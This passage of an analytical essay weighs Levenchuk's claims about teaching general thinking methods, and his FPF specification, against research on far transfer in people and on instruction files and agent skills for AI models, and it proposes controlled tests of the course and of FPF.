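If Levenchuk's account is right, people trained in the fundamental methods should handle unfamiliar problems faster and better in any field. Psychologists call this *far transfer*, or improvement on problems that look nothing like the ones used in training. It is much harder to produce than *near transfer*, which is improvement on similar problems.

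A good test would need a comparison group. The school could take 200 applicants and choose half of them at random to wait a year before starting. The random choice matters because, as Levenchuk says, adults come to commercial courses already interested, so they might have improved anyway. A third group should spend as many hours on an ordinary subject such as accounting, because a year of studying anything might help. At the end of the year, everyone would work on problems from fields that nobody had trained in, such as a hospital's operating schedule or a museum's storage. They could use notebooks and computers, and the graders would not know who had taken the course.

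### How the school checks learning

Aisystant's *States of a student in the course of learning thinking* describes how a student progresses from realizing their ignorance to mastery. The school checks this progress largely through quizzes modelled on the *concept inventory*, a type of test from physics teaching in which some wrong answers match common sense. For example, many students can recite Newton's third law but still believe that a table does not push back on a finger. The school's quizzes include similarly tempting wrong answers about ideas such as functional and constructive parts.

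Levenchuk acknowledges that people who memorize the textbook do well on the quizzes, which he compares to testing cyclists on where the brakes are. He also writes that understanding something in physics does not make a student smarter at other tasks, which is consistent with most research on transfer.

Levenchuk says that mastery appears only in real projects, where students first have to work out which objects matter, perhaps under pressure from a manager. Students therefore apply the course to their own work. As evidence that this helps, he mentions students who return after using the material by accident and getting unexpectedly strong results. He gives no before-and-after scores and no comparison group. Students who got nothing from the course have less reason to return, so those who do probably make it look more effective than it is.

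### Research on people

The most discouraging research is on cognitive training, in which people practise memory exercises, chess, music or video games to try to become better thinkers. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, but all these programmes had little or no effect on skills unlike those practised, such as reasoning. After the researchers allowed for placebo effects and the tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on such skills was zero.

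Studies of chess lessons show why those corrections matter. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet found that chess lessons raised children's academic and cognitive scores by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average child to roughly the 63rd percentile. But few of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the novelty of the lessons may explain some of the gain.

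Unlike a memory game, Levenchuk's course teaches rules of reasoning, and some such rules do seem to transfer. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones. A short session of explanation or worked examples made people more likely to apply the rule to everyday problems, and combining the two helped most.

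One of their experiments comes close to what the school means by mastery. The researchers telephoned students on a statistics course and pretended to be running a survey about sport, without telling them that the questions involved statistics. By the end of term, students were more likely to give statistical explanations, for example that a baseball player with an outstanding first season had probably been lucky and would do less well in the second.

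The benefit can fade, though. In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett taught the same rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people did equally well in both fields. Two weeks later they did worse in the field they had not practised, but still better than people with no training.

Longer training can also change everyday reasoning. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. Over two years, psychology students improved by about 70% on everyday problems about statistics and research methods. Medical students also improved, but chemistry students did not. The students chose their own subjects, so this was not a randomized experiment, but the pattern fits what each subject teaches.

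Training in formal logic helped much less. In *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak and colleagues (1986) found that a whole university course in logic barely helped students with a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Brief training in how obligations work helped more.

The stack's methods may therefore differ a lot in how well they transfer. Rationality and research have the best support, because they include the statistical and methodological rules tested in these experiments. Logic probably needs practice on realistic cases, which the school tries to provide. The experiments did not test conceptualization or ontology, which matter more to Levenchuk's account than statistics does.

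### Does training matter more than inborn IQ?

Schooling is a better comparison for the stack than a half-hour lesson because it is long and covers many subjects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points, with an average of 3.4.

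People who score higher tend to stay in education longer, and the estimates vary with how the studies accounted for this. Studies that adjusted for earlier test scores found a gain of about 1 point per year of education. Studies of changes in the law, such as a higher school-leaving age, found about 2. Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school found about 5.

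This is good evidence that education can raise general ability, and it counts against the view that IQ is fixed at birth. It doesn't support Levenchuk's claim that inborn IQ "is not of great importance". At the average rate, three years of education would add about 10 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, if the gains add up from year to year. Someone who started 30 points behind would still not catch up, and the person ahead could get the same education.

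Twin studies also suggest that inherited differences matter. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins and estimated that genes explained 41% of the variation in general cognitive ability at age nine and 66% at seventeen. These figures describe differences among people brought up and taught in existing ways, so they do not limit what a new kind of teaching could achieve. Levenchuk could be right that the stack would change how much inherited differences matter, but he would need results to show it.

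The course text suggests a reply to the negative findings. The school teaches the methods together, has students practise them until they are fluent, and expects them to think with notes and models. Aisystant compares this to sport, where three years of training will not produce a champion but will make someone stand out dramatically from ordinary people. A few weeks of memory exercises, with no notebook allowed in the final test, do not test whether such training works.

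This is a fair reason not to treat the brain-training results as a refutation. But it only explains why the claim might still be true despite those studies, and it would apply as well to any other long and varied course, including an ordinary degree. It also doesn't show how much of any benefit comes from the tools. If graduates do better because they write things down, a one-page instruction to keep notes might produce much of the same benefit.

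### Written procedures for AI models

AI models are easier to test than people, because the same model can attempt the same problem with and without a set of instructions.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of Levenchuk's idea in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They took 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as selective attention, verification and breaking a problem into parts, and looked for the sequences of these elements most associated with correct answers. They then had an AI model turn each sequence into plain instructions. The instructions for a dilemma, for example, were to isolate the competing positions, generate ways to resolve them and trace where each one leads. Fifteen open-weight models attempted 50 problems of each of eleven types, with and without this guidance.

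The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals or several possible solutions, and 18.8 points on dilemmas alone. But the average gain across all fifteen models and all problem types was only 0.9 points, and the five weakest models lost 3.6. The researchers attribute this to the added difficulty of following a plan while solving a problem. This fits Levenchuk's view that a method helps only once its user is fluent in it, but it is less encouraging for the idea of simply giving a model a method.

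The order of the elements also somewhat supports the stack. In algorithmic and diagnostic problems, the successful sequences began with identifying the relevant features, which is roughly what conceptualization and composure are for. Models more often started building a solution straight away.

The gains may not carry over to problems in Levenchuk's sense, where the type is unclear, because the researchers had already sorted the test problems by type and matched the guidance to each type. When a problem had no checkable answer, an AI judge compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Some of the gain on dilemmas may therefore mean only that the answers had become more like Claude's.

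Most of the other evidence concerns *agent skills*. These are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an AI agent can open while it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. On 87 realistic tasks, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task on detecting network intrusions, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

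These gains are large, but nearly all of them come from what Levenchuk would call applied methods. The most useful files contained details that an agent could not easily guess, such as the quirks of a data source or the required format of an output. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points), perhaps because models already know more of the relevant procedures in those fields. The researchers note that they did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from the extra context.

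When agents had to write their own skills, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than those of agents with no skills in the three combinations tested. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written, and sometimes it followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

Even good skills can hurt performance. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others, in some cases because the agent struggled to follow the recommended procedure. *Think with Skills* (2026) describes this as a gap between receiving expert guidance and turning it into steps for the task, and proposes training models to write a plan in pseudocode first. The school draws much the same distinction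 between students who are "informed" and those who have mastered the material.

Skills seem to work partly by keeping an agent on track, as Levenchuk says practised patterns do for people. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) attributes 65.7% of the cases it analysed to a skill steadying the agent's procedure, and only 4.5% to a skill supplying explicit knowledge.

Transfer is also a problem for machines. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) refined two versions of a skill for handling PDF files, each using experience from a single job. The version for project managers improved their results by 11.7 points, and the one for data scientists improved theirs by 6.2. Swapping the versions lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries for executives, while data scientists wanted to extract data, so each version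 had become too specialized.

In a related test, skills refined using the work of several models reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's work. This supports Levenchuk's preference for methods that work across many settings, although these skills were still for particular kinds of office work.

### FPF in use

Research on skills gives mixed guidance about FPF, which is far longer than a typical skill file. In January 2026, Levenchuk put FPF at about 50,000 lines and 4 megabytes, roughly 800 times the 4.8-kilobyte median for a set of skill instructions in the SkillsBench survey. In the same research, compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 percentage points, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7.

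That comparison is not decisive because the longer documents accompanied different tasks. Levenchuk also tells users to attach the specification as a searchable file instead of pasting all of it into a prompt, so that the assistant retrieves only the relevant passages. FPF's usefulness then depends partly on whether the assistant finds the right ones.

In the December 2025 introduction, Levenchuk warns that FPF will not think for its users, and that without good questions they can still get "very confident, well-structured nonsense". He adds that FPF amplifies whatever style of thinking they bring, so someone who chases fashions will get a better catalogue of them.

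The structure could also make the nonsense harder to spot. In the reasoning study by Li, Kargupta and colleagues, people's reasoning was noticeably less coherent when they got the answer wrong, but models' reasoning stayed coherent almost regardless of whether the answer was right. A model's well-organized argument is therefore weak evidence that its conclusion is right, and FPF is designed to make arguments well organized.

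Other developers have built on FPF. *FPF Reference* is a searchable wiki of the specification with a server that lets AI tools look up its patterns. Forgeplan, which makes a tool that uses some of FPF's ideas, has published an explainer, *FPF*, that applies them to payment systems, radiology reports and a couple arguing about whether to move. These examples are illustrations, and Forgeplan does not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

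NeoLabHQ's *fpf* is a plugin for AI coding agents. When a user asks a question, such as which database to use, the agent proposes three to five competing answers. It checks each one for logical consistency, looks for evidence and scores the reliability of those that pass. The user then makes the decision, and the plugin records the reasons. NeoLabHQ loads the core specification directly into a model's context, where it takes up about 600,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Levenchuk advises attaching it as a file instead.

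Plugins like this are evidence that people find FPF interesting enough to use, but not that it improves their decisions. To test that, researchers could give one model the same project decisions with FPF, with a one-page checklist, and with no extra instructions, then have experts grade the results blind. Teams that already use the plugin could also check whether options with higher scores turn out well more often. In NeoLabHQ's example, one way of storing frequently used data scores 0.85 and another 0.72.
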